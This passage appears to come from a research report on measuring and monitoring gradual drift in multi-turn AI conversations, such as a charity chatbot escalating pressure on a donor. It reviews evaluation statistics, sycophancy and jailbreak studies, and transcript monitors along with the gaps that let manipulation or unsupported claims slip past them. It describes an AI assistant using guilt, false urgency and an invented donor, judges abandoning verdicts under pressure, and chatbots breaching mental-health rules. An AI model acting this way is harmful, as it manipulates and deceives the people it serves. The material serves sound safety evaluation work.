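Without an assigned goal, the model also has no goal to drift from, so a rater has to compare its replies with the developer's general policies or with its own early replies. This limits what we can learn from the records about a persuader. A model that gives in to users in long chats might be more likely to stop asking Dana for money than to threaten her. But if she already believed that only she could save the village, the same tendency could make the model agree with her, which would help it get the $20.

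### What developers have changed

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks the rules after many more messages. The statement confirms the direction of the effect, but OpenAI gave no rates to show its size. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said in August 2025 that chatbots can have trouble recognising when their responses have become absurd in long conversations.

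By then, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions. Safety researchers had proposed this after the study with MIT, but some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). However, the new model may receive the conversation history in which the drift occurred.

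The company then updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% on those related to suicide. These are OpenAI's own tests, and Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

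In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", the change that most directly addresses gradual drift. They are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The summaries currently cover only self-harm and harm to others. A conversation like Brooks's, in which a man becomes convinced that his formula will save the world, could run for weeks without involving either.

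## Judging one reply compared with judging the whole conversation

Tests for drift have to look beyond a single message, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, because they can detect a change only by comparing at least two points in a conversation.

### Four test designs

The simplest design scores a model's reply to a single prompt. It measures only how the model starts, so it misses every kind of drift. If the charity had tested its assistant this way, it would have seen a plain request for $20 and a pressure score of 1.

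Researchers can also score only the last reply, after reading the conversation that led to it. The judge in the Attempt to Persuade Eval reads dialogues this way, once per round. In Dana's conversation, this design catches the guilt and the deadline at turn 6, but it can't show whether the assistant had used them since turn 1. It would also miss an assistant that threatened her at turn 3 but had stopped by turn 6.

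Scoring every turn is the most direct way to see tactic escalation, but it can miss stance drift, which shows only when a rater compares messages. For example, the assistant might call a charity's overheads low at turn 2 and high at turn 5 without being pushy either time. A pressure scale also makes goal abandonment look like good behaviour, since an off-topic message, such as one about hotels, scores 0.

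A rater can instead give the whole transcript one score. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) does this for sycophancy. In its test, a simulated user and a model write five messages each. An LLM judge then scores the transcript from 1 (a pass) to 4 based on the model's worst lapse, and a later apology doesn't improve the score. This method is useful for finding serious lapses, but an assistant that started at 4 and then improved would get the same score as Dana's.

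A single score can also hide a trade-off, so the researchers separately score whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings. Telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy cut its sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

A judge that reads the whole conversation may still overlook escalation. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three LLM judges rated the severity of action sequences by AI agents. When a later step made a harmful action worse, all three rated the sequence as if only the earlier action had happened.

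### Mean, maximum and slope

The scores for Dana's six turns were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Their mean is 13/6, or 2.17, and their maximum is 4. A straight line fitted to them has the slope

Σ(t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)² = 10.5/17.5 = 0.6

where t is the turn, s the score, and a bar marks an average. Pressure therefore rises by 0.6 points per turn. If a score of 3 counts as a breach, the first breach comes at turn 5.

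The table shows the same six scores in other orders.

| Scores in order | Mean | Maximum | Last score | Slope | First turn at 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.17 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.17 | 4 | 1 | −0.60 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.17 | 4 | 1 | −0.03 | 3 |

The mean and maximum scores can be the same for an assistant that escalates, one that calms down, and one that escalates and then calms down. Distinguishing them requires a measure that uses the order of the turns.

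The slope is 0 for an assistant that scores 4 at every turn, so researchers should also report the starting level. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, the slope is 0.43, which looks like a steady rise. Researchers can tell the two patterns apart by the largest jump between neighbouring turns, which is 3 points in this example and 1 point in Dana's conversation.

Rating errors also matter in short chats. In the FIGS study, pairs of trained human raters gave a transcript the same score only 53% to 55% of the time, though they were within one point of each other over 90% of the time. That implies an error of roughly 0.6 points per score. If raters of Dana's messages were about as consistent, the slope of 0.6 would have a margin of error of about ±0.3. Over ten turns, the margin would shrink to about ±0.13.

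### Time to the first breach

Many conversations end without a breach. Statisticians call these cases *right-censored*, meaning that any breach would have come after observation stopped. Leaving them out can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A breaches at turn 10 in all ten of its chats, while model B breaches at turn 4 in two chats and reaches the 20-turn limit without a breach in the other eight. The average breach turn is 10 for A and 4 for B, so B looks worse. If each chat without a breach counts as 20 turns, the averages are 10 for A and 16.8 for B, so B looks better.

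*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this properly. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance of a first breach at turn t among conversations that have had none so far:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

where T is the turn of the first breach. The share of conversations still unbroken after turn t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

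A Kaplan–Meier curve plots this share, counting each conversation for as long as it was observed. If ten visitors start a chat, two leave after turn 3, and two of the remaining eight see their first breach at turn 5, the hazard at turn 5 is 2/8, or 25%. The method assumes that visitors don't leave for reasons connected with the risk. This fails if they leave because they sense that the assistant is about to get pushy.

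*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this method to models that face up to eight rounds of challenges, and counts the first wrong answer as the breach. It includes only conversations in which the model's initial answer was right, since a model that is wrong from the start hasn't drifted.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku up to 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. Of the agents tested, 17.6% took the small reward, including 6.2% that took it at the first opportunity. About a third of the failures therefore couldn't be drift, because those agents had never chosen to wait.

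If the hazard stays flat, longer conversations fail more often only because they have more turns in which to fail. A rising hazard suggests that the model becomes less resistant as the conversation continues. A falling hazard is harder to interpret because it can occur even when the risk within each chat stays the same. Suppose half of all chats have a 50% risk of failure at every turn and the other half have a 1% risk. The overall hazard falls from about 26% at turn 1 to 4% at turn 5 because most of the risky chats have already failed.

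### Up to 20 turns with a virtual patient

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, January 2026) measured time to first breach in mental health conversations. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients, each of whom pressured three chatbots for up to 20 turns. A breach could be a promise that the patient would definitely be fine, an offer to act as a therapist, or support for a harmful belief. GPT-5.2 also judged every reply, and the chat stopped at the first breach.

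In the fixed version, the patient followed a planned escalation regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the adaptive version, the patient looked for weak points in each reply and pressed on them. Chatbots breached in 87.3% of the fixed conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones, but the average breach came at turn 9.21 in the fixed version and turn 4.64 in the adaptive version.

Those averages cover only the chats that had a breach. The fourth column below gives averages recalculated from the published figures, counting each chat without a breach as 20 turns.

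| Model | Breach rate, fixed | Average breach turn, fixed | Same, with unbroken chats as 20 | Average breach turn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 9.4 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 11.2 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 11.2 | 4.02 |

Under fixed pressure, Grok-3 appears to breach soonest when only conversations with a breach are counted, but it lasts as long as Gemini 2.5 Flash when conversations without a breach are included.

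The study shows that a test of the first reply would miss most of these breaches, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbots' resistance declined gradually. The fixed plans started with small talk. One patient, for example, was to spend the first six rounds chatting about busy shifts at a café and trouble with a roommate. A breach at turn 9 could therefore be the chatbot's immediate response to its first difficult request. Adaptive patients may have made such requests sooner. Cheng and colleagues could check this by starting a new chat with each message that led to a breach.

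Another reason for caution is that the same agent planned the adaptive pressure and decided whether it had worked. Every chat stopped at the first breach, so the results can't show whether a chatbot would have recovered or got worse.

### One challenge compared with ten

*Jagged Judges*, a Meta study from August 2026, more directly compares one turn of pressure with ten. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged texts, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The researchers then challenged each verdict. Scripted challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the adaptive version, another model wrote each challenge after reading the conversation so far.

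The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. On the 1-to-5 scale, a change generally means a move of at least two points.

| Challenge | Yes or no, turn 1 | Yes or no, turn 10 | 1-to-5 scale, turn 1 | 1-to-5 scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert opinion | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Invented consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
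| Mix of the above | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

The invented consensus would have been the most effective challenge in a one-turn test, but by turn 10 the adaptive persuader had overtaken it on both scales. Repeating a counterargument for nine more turns added only about four points.

The scale also affects whether a change looks sudden or gradual. When yes-or-no verdicts changed, they mostly did so at the first challenge, whereas ratings from 1 to 5 moved over several turns. Part of this difference comes from the counting rule, under which a judge that moves one point at turn 1 and another at turn 5 counts as changing only at turn 5.

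Asking again in a separate conversation, without any pressure, changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. This is a useful minimum for comparison, but a neutral ten-turn chat, in which the user repeatedly asks the judge to restate its verdict, would better match the ten-turn results.

The study's headline range for adaptive pressure, 62% to 91%, is higher than the figures in the table because it counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders changed it. Selecting borderline texts also raised the rates for the scripted challenges and their mix, which were 5 to 13 percentage points lower on an ordinary sample from one dataset. Adaptive pressure changed about the same share of verdicts in both samples.

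Where the right answer was known, most verdict changes moved away from it: 56% to 63% under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive pressure. Judges that start out mostly right have more correct verdicts than wrong ones to change, so these shares don't prove that the judges ignored good arguments. But the results do suggest that researchers shouldn't let a model under test argue with its judge.

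### Whether persuasion tests agree

A good measure of one conversation may predict little about a different persuasion task. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models in October. Some tests asked for one piece of writing, while others lasted up to 15 rounds. In the test most like Dana's case, the model played a con artist who had up to ten rounds to get a donation from a simulated target with $100.

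The tests ranked the models very differently, and seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among the five most capable models, the ones regulators worry about most, it was 0.00, though five models are too few for a precise estimate.

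Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Leaving out attempts that a model refused or left empty, instead of scoring them as zero, raised the average correlation to 0.34. Some models also refused indirectly. In a test that required arguments for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the simulated target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model that could manipulate very well can therefore get a low manipulation score because it won't do so.

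Scoring refusals as zero also hides drift. In the longer tests, a refusal at any turn ends the conversation, so a con artist that lies for four turns and then refuses can get the same zero as one that refuses at once.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also checked whether tests with similar formats agreed more. Tests that shared a format, such as a dialogue, had an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for tests that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding more turns evidently doesn't make tests measure the same thing. All nine tests score how well the persuasion works, and none tracks how the persuader behaves from turn to turn, so even if two tests agreed perfectly on which model persuades best, they wouldn't show which model escalates.

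### Simulated users that drift

A simulated user can drift too, and a rater may then blame the assistant for the change. If a simulated Dana agrees at turn 4 despite instructions to hesitate, the assistant will stop asking, which could look like goal abandonment. If she becomes angrier than instructed, the assistant may push harder in response.

In an example from *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated customer was told to try booking Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but it skipped to Friday after Monday failed. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift from instructions within eight rounds, so drift could appear well before the end of a 20-turn test.

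Training can reduce the problem. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cut inconsistency by over 55% by rewarding simulated patients, students and chat partners for staying consistent.

They can rate the simulated user's messages as well as the persuader's. An audit in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found that 96 of 100 messages matched the user's instructions. If each message has an independent 4% chance of an error, about a third of chats with ten user messages will still contain at least one. They can also repeat the test with a different simulator. Pulipaka and colleagues found similar sycophancy rates with three different simulated users, so that result probably isn't specific to one of them.

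### Judges that misread degrees of pressure

LLM judges have trouble grading intensity, which affects the summary measures in different ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 models marked essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above human markers and the harshest 189 points below. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations didn't show this difference in severity.

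If a judge rated each of Dana's messages one point too low, the slope would still be 0.6, but the first breach would move from turn 5 to turn 6. The essay judges also tended to rate weak essays too high and strong ones too low, though chance accounts for some of that pattern. A judge that halved the distances between Dana's scores in this way would cut the slope to 0.3. Researchers comparing two persuaders therefore need to use the same version of the same judge for both. They should also have people check some messages at each level of pressure, because checking only mild messages wouldn't reveal that the judge underrates harsh ones.

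### More turns, more chances to fail

A persuader has more chances to use a manipulative tactic in a longer conversation even if its behaviour never changes, so a higher failure rate in longer conversations is not by itself evidence of drift.

The FIGS study reports that 94% of the sycophancy failures its judge cited came after the first reply, and presents this as a sign that sycophancy builds up. But each chat has five replies, so 80% would come after the first if failures were spread evenly. The most common failure was giving up a position under pressure, which can't happen until the model has stated a position. The simulated users' plans also tend to add pressure as the chat continues, so the 14-point difference is weak evidence that the models themselves became more prone to give in.

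Unequal chat lengths also complicate comparisons between models. A model whose chats last longer has more chances to reach a high maximum score, while a long, mild ending can lower its mean. Comparing models at the same turn helps, but the chats that reach turn 10 may be the ones in which the target kept resisting.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored facts about a user distort a model's answers, for example by bringing a private fear into an unrelated request, in both repeated single-turn tests and conversations. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question in three separate attempts, irrelevant facts affected at least one answer for 64% of the questions. When similar questions came at the end of a conversation, irrelevant facts affected at least one turn in 66% of chats that led up to the question naturally and 70% of chats that began on an unrelated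 subject. If each chat gave the model about three chances to fail, repetition accounts for nearly all of the failures.

### Separating accumulation from repetition

A similar control could show whether earlier messages make Dana's assistant pushier or whether it just has more opportunities to push. Researchers would run many chats in three versions:

- **Normal conversation.** The assistant writes six messages and sees the full history each time.
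- **Fresh starts.** A new copy of the assistant writes each of the six messages. It sees the system prompt and everything Dana has said so far, combined into one message, but none of the assistant's earlier appeals.
- **Unrelated history.** These copies see the same information after an exchange about something else, such as recipes, that makes the input as long as in the normal conversation.

Suppose the assistant reaches a score of 3 at least once in 45% of the normal conversations, 25% of the sets of fresh starts and 27% of the sets with an unrelated history. Repetition and Dana's messages would account for 25 of the 45 percentage points, and length for another 2. The remaining 18 would come from the earlier exchange, most likely from the assistant's appeals. If scores also rose from the first fresh start to the sixth, Dana's messages would be causing at least part of that increase.

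Researchers need to run the fresh starts instead of calculating the expected rate from the rate for single replies. If 5% of single replies are manipulative, six independent attempts should produce at least one manipulative reply 26% of the time. But if the assistant always manipulates the same 5% of visitors and never the rest, six attempts per visitor will produce a manipulative reply for only 5% of visitors.

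Studies of other tasks already use parts of this design. *TurnFlow* (2026) reports that models passed many tasks they had failed over several turns when they were given all the same information at the start. Summaries of the conversation and prompts to self-correct raised the pass rate by no more than 0.6%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses single messages that include a proposal and the user's decision to accept or reject it, for tasks in which the user's request may change. A fresh start for Dana's assistant could similarly mention that she has already turned down two requests, without showing how the assistant worded them.

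One weakness of the fresh starts is that a single long message from Dana reads differently from a chat, which might by itself change the assistant's tone. Another version could keep the chat format but replace the assistant's earlier appeals with plain, factual messages, which would also test for self-continuation.

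## Monitors that read the transcript

The measures so far mostly describe a conversation after it has ended. A *runtime monitor* is a program that scores a conversation as it happens and can trigger an intervention. The monitors in this section need only the text of the chat, so they can run alongside commercial chatbots whose internal activity outsiders can't inspect.

### What a monitor reads and when it acts

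The designer of a monitor has to decide which messages it reads, what it stores, how it scores the messages and when it acts. In Dana's chat, the monitor should at least read the assistant's messages, since the assistant is applying the pressure. Dana's messages would help it tell whether the assistant was answering her question or making an unprompted appeal. The system prompt would let it compare the assistant's claims with what the charity had told the assistant.

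A monitor without memory can detect an appeal to guilt at turn 5, but not that pressure has risen since turn 1. Rereading the whole transcript at every turn solves this but takes more compute, so many designs compromise by keeping a single running number, updated with a score for each message. That score can come from an LLM judge, a small classifier or a fixed formula.

The monitor then compares its score with a threshold. It can do this before the model replies, after the model writes a reply but before the person reads it, or after delivery. If the alarm comes after Dana has read the appeal to guilt, it can only affect the next message. Checking the reply before delivery can keep her from seeing the appeal, but it makes her wait.

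*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests a monitor meant to stop people from using a chatbot to manipulate someone else, such as a romantic partner. One check reads the user's messages before the model replies, and a second reads the reply in context. After an alarm, the user gets a fixed refusal and the conversation ends.

The test used 1,000 five-turn conversations, half with would-be manipulators and half with potential victims. Without a gate, eight models helped 78.9% of the manipulators on average. The average fell to 13.0% with the gate before the reply, 10.1% with the gate after it, and 0% with both. However, the researchers identified the victims for HRGuard, which skipped their conversations, so the main results don't measure how often it would wrongly stop a victim who needed help.

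The gate that runs before the reply cut harmful help to 8% or less for seven models, but only from 74.0% to 72.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result looks like a technical fault, because the gate reads only the user's messages, which were the same for every model.

### Adding up small increases

The statistician E. S. Page published a simple rule for detecting gradual change in 1954. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

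Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here x is the score of the current message, m is the normal score, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The running total S grows when x is above m + k and shrinks when x is below it, but never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

For Dana's chat, suppose m is 1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.

| Turn | Pressure score x | x − m − k | Running total S |
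|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at turn 5, when the assistant first uses guilt. A rule that requires a score of 4 raises it at turn 6, when the invented donor appears. A rule that requires a 3 would also have raised it at turn 5, so CUSUM's advantage here depends on which threshold it is compared with.

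The advantage is clearer when pressure stays moderately high. If the assistant scored 2 at every turn, S would rise by 0.5 each time and reach the threshold at turn 4, while a rule that requires a 3 would never trigger an alarm. A single 3 among a series of 1s would raise S to 1.5, after which S would fall back to zero without an alarm.

Whether an alarm after four scores of 2 is desirable depends on how much emotion is acceptable, a judgement built into the values of m and k. The charity should also estimate m with the same judge that scores the live chats, so that a lenient or harsh judge doesn't shift the alarm.

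HRGuard keeps a similar total but forgets in a different way:

cₜ = max(0, 0.85cₜ₋₁ + rₜ)

The risk score r rises with signs such as secrecy or financial grooming and falls when the model refuses or gives protective advice. CUSUM subtracts a fixed amount at each turn, whereas HRGuard keeps 85% of the previous total, so 44% of an old score remains after five turns. HRGuard raises an alarm when the total reaches 6, when a single turn reaches 5, or when certain severe signs appear.

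### Three signals of accumulating risk

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik built and tested a monitor for what they call Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA), harm that builds up over a conversation in which each message looks acceptable (*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, July 2026). The monitor calculates three signals after every turn.

| Signal | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
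| Semantic drift | S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ) | The conversation moves away from the user's stated purpose |
| Information accumulation | S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ | The model reveals more and more about the same person or organisation |
| Compliance gradient | S₃ = −(slope of refusals) | The model refuses less often than before |

In the drift signal, the vector e₀ represents the user's original purpose and eₜ represents a summary of the conversation so far. The cosine between them is 1 when they point in the same direction, so S₁ starts near zero.

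For information accumulation, the software lists the facts that the model has revealed about each person or organisation k. The weight w is the sum of their sensitivities, and a is the share of the possible facts revealed. Suppose there are four possible facts about a person, with sensitivities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. As the model reveals them in that order, S₂ goes from 0.004 to 0.05, then 0.28, then 1. Squaring a makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts.

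The compliance gradient is the slope of a line fitted to recent refusals, with the sign reversed. It uses a six-turn window by default, so it reacts slowly. A chat as short as Dana's would fill that window only at the end.

The simplest version of the monitor combines the signals in a weighted sum:

CRA = 0.35(S₁/2) + 0.45S₂ + 0.20σ(κS₃)

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and κ sets how quickly it responds. By default, a score of 0.45 triggers a warning. When the refusal rate is steady, S₃ is 0 and σ is 0.5, so even an uneventful chat scores at least 0.10. The researchers' harmless example stays below 0.09, which is possible because they drew the illustrative curves by hand.

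Dana's conversation would score about 0.10 throughout. It stays on the subject of wells, reveals little about anyone, and contains no refusals. The monitor would therefore miss both the guilt and the lie, because its signals are designed to detect users who gradually extract something from a model.

### How well the CRA monitor worked

Mishra and colleagues tested it on 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight turns. Half became harmful, and the other half were matched harmless conversations on similar subjects. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

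| Version | Original wording | Reworded conversations | Attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |

With a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful conversations, the weighted sum also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. Many harmless twins discussed famous people such as Marie Curie, whose names and biographies raised the information signal. On the attacks written by people, the sum usually ranked harmless conversations above harmful ones, probably because people in ordinary chats change the subject more often than attackers do.

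CRA-Net, a small neural network that learns how the signals develop over time, did much better. Part of its near-perfect first result came from memorising phrases, since the score fell when the researchers reworded the conversations. It also failed on unfamiliar kinds of attack, scoring 0.447 and 0.000 on two of the three types when the researchers left each one out of its training.

CRA-Net's AUROC of 0.919 on attacks written by people is encouraging, but at the alarm threshold set on synthetic data, the network caught only 20.7% of those attacks, with 1.8% false alarms. The harmful and harmless chats also came from different collections, so the network may have learned differences between the collections other than harmfulness.

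General-purpose tools were more accurate than CRA-Net. GPT-4o-mini, reading each full transcript, separated the synthetic conversations perfectly. Qwen3Guard, a small open safety model, scored 0.997 on the attacks written by people. CRA-Net's main advantages are its speed and its explanation of which signal rose.

### Comparing a conversation with its task

A monitor for a persuader could instead check whether the model is still following its instructions. The Intent Drift Score in *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* combines signals about meaning, structure and timing into one number. Its correlation with human ratings is above 0.82, and it identifies drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE. Those are fairly weak baselines for this task, because they measure word overlap and were not designed to detect drift.

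The Intent Drift Score is also "prefix-monotone", meaning it can't go down as the conversation gets longer. This suits a record of the worst point reached, but an assistant that apologised and returned to plain facts would keep its high score.

The Role-Goal-Evidence monitor from August 2026 keeps three scores and can recover. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, designed it for agents that carry out a task over many steps. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of things that need doing. After each step, it fills in a form about what the agent did, and fixed formulas turn the answers into three deviations from 0 to 1:

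- Role is high if the agent does things outside the job the user gave it.
- Goal is high if the agent pursues a different aim or keeps going after finishing.
- Evidence is high if the agent relies on claims that neither the task nor its observations support.

The monitor takes a weighted average of the three and adds as much as 0.25 if all of them exceed 0.40. If all three are 0.7, for example, the score is 0.7 + 0.125 = 0.825. The monitor also keeps a running total that fades over time, so it can raise an alarm for one large deviation or several smaller ones. Since everything after the form is arithmetic, an auditor can trace which answers led to an alarm.

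He and colleagues tested it on 248 recorded runs involving desktop tasks, financial documents and patient records. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, it had an F1 score above 93% for detecting drift on each kind of task. It raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the harmless runs. The F1 score combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct.

It did much worse on "pseudo-consistency", in which an agent appears to be working on the right task but leaves a required part undone, relies on weak evidence or continues after finishing. The median F1 across tasks and models was 18.2%. GPT-4o reached 98.4% on desktop tasks, because a saved file or a changed setting shows that the task is done. Reading documents leaves no such sign, and careful checking looks much like pointless repetition.

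Persuasion has the same problem, because a payment would show that Dana has donated, but nothing on the website would show that she has decided not to. When she says she will think about it, a monitor has to guess whether the assistant's task is finished or whether one more message is reasonable.

The Evidence score could still help with the invented donor, since neither the system prompt nor the conversation mentions anyone doubling gifts. A monitor with access to both could flag the claim as unsupported but couldn't prove it false. He and colleagues didn't test their monitor on persuasion.

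### Five detectors on 100-turn chats

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) compared CUSUM with four other standard detectors. Page–Hinkley is a close relative of CUSUM, EWMA gives recent values more weight, DDM tracks error rates, and ADWIN compares older stretches of data with newer ones. All five monitored the quality of a model's reasoning rather than its persuasion.

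GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 conversations of 100 turns, keeping track of details such as a budget or warehouse stock. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. None of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across the models.

One reason is that the available signals didn't track accuracy. As GPT-4o-mini's answers got worse, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike, and their similarity score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was reasoning consistently from wrong figures. A persuader that settles into applying steady pressure to a user could look equally stable.

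Another reason is that the decline began at the first turn, before the detectors had any normal behaviour to compare it with. Şenol therefore ran a version in which the model received a correct summary instead of the history, which kept accuracy high until the questions became harder at scheduled points. CUSUM, applied to accuracy, then detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a change.

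The design put the detectors at somewhat of a disadvantage because they couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and the first scheduled change sometimes came at turn 34. Without that delay, CUSUM found more of the drops in accuracy, but a live monitor has no answer key for measuring accuracy. On coherence, which needs no answer key, CUSUM found only 5 to 8 of 18 changes per model.

A single conversation may also contain too little data. For a simple threshold on average accuracy, with 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the smallest detectable drop is

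δ = (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√n

where n is the number of answers in the average, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80%, 20 answers from one chat can reveal a drop of about 24 percentage points. Pooling six chats lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. In simulations of the actual detectors, one chat was enough only for drops of around 50 points.

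Pooling could show the charity that a new version of the assistant applies more pressure at turn 5 than the old one did, but not whether Dana is under pressure. A five-step pressure score contains more information than a right-or-wrong answer, so monitoring one persuasive chat may be easier than these figures suggest. But Dana's chat has only six scores, and the pressure starts rising at the third, so her monitor would have to learn what is normal from other visitors' conversations.

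### A classifier that confused its categories

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested a different kind of monitor on medical chats in which another model pushed GPT-4.1 mini for harmful advice over four turns. The monitor, also GPT-4.1 mini, sorted each user message into one of five types of risk or marked it harmless. If it found a risk, the software tagged the message with the name of the risk and instructions for how the chatbot should respond.

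The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, mostly because it labelled risky messages with the wrong type of risk. These errors rose from 3.7% to 50.0% of messages, while the share it wrongly marked as harmless stayed between 1% and 7%. The tags still reduced unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%, so a warning was apparently useful even when its label was wrong.

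The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the classifier. All of these conversations were attacks, so a fixed warning on every message might have worked as well. The advantage of a classifier is that it can leave harmless questions alone, but this one flagged 45% of them. A version based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16%. The harmless questions came from a test set written to resemble dangerous requests, so the rate for ordinary patients would probably be lower.

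For Dana's assistant, a monitor that only judges whether a message is too pushy may stay more reliable over a long chat than one that must tell guilt-tripping from false urgency. Labeling exactly which tactic a message uses matters more if people will read the label.

### Watching the user or the persuader

Most research on transcript monitors treats the user as the threat. For example, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to assess the user before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, considers an innocent and a hostile explanation, gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and then answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% without this training. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of sensitive but harmless requests.

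In TRACE, the same model writes the replies and monitors the conversation. This may work against a hostile user, but it is a weak safeguard when the model is the persuader and has itself drifted, because its assessment depends on the same history.

| Monitor | Whose conduct it mainly checks |
|---|---|
| CRA, TRACE and the medical classifier | The user's, though CRA also tracks what the model reveals and refuses |
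| HRGuard | A user who wants to manipulate someone else, and the model's help |
| Intent Drift Score | The conversation's, compared with the user's intent |
| Role-Goal-Evidence | The agent's own steps |
| AI Watchdog and DISARM | The model's attempts to influence the user |

AI Watchdog and DISARM are the closest to what Dana needs. In *AI Watchdog* (August 2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues put a cartoon dog beside a chatbot window. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each exchange for flattery, brand favouritism, claims to have human feelings, unrequested topics and harmful advice. When it found one, the dog barked and the user saw a short prompt to reflect.

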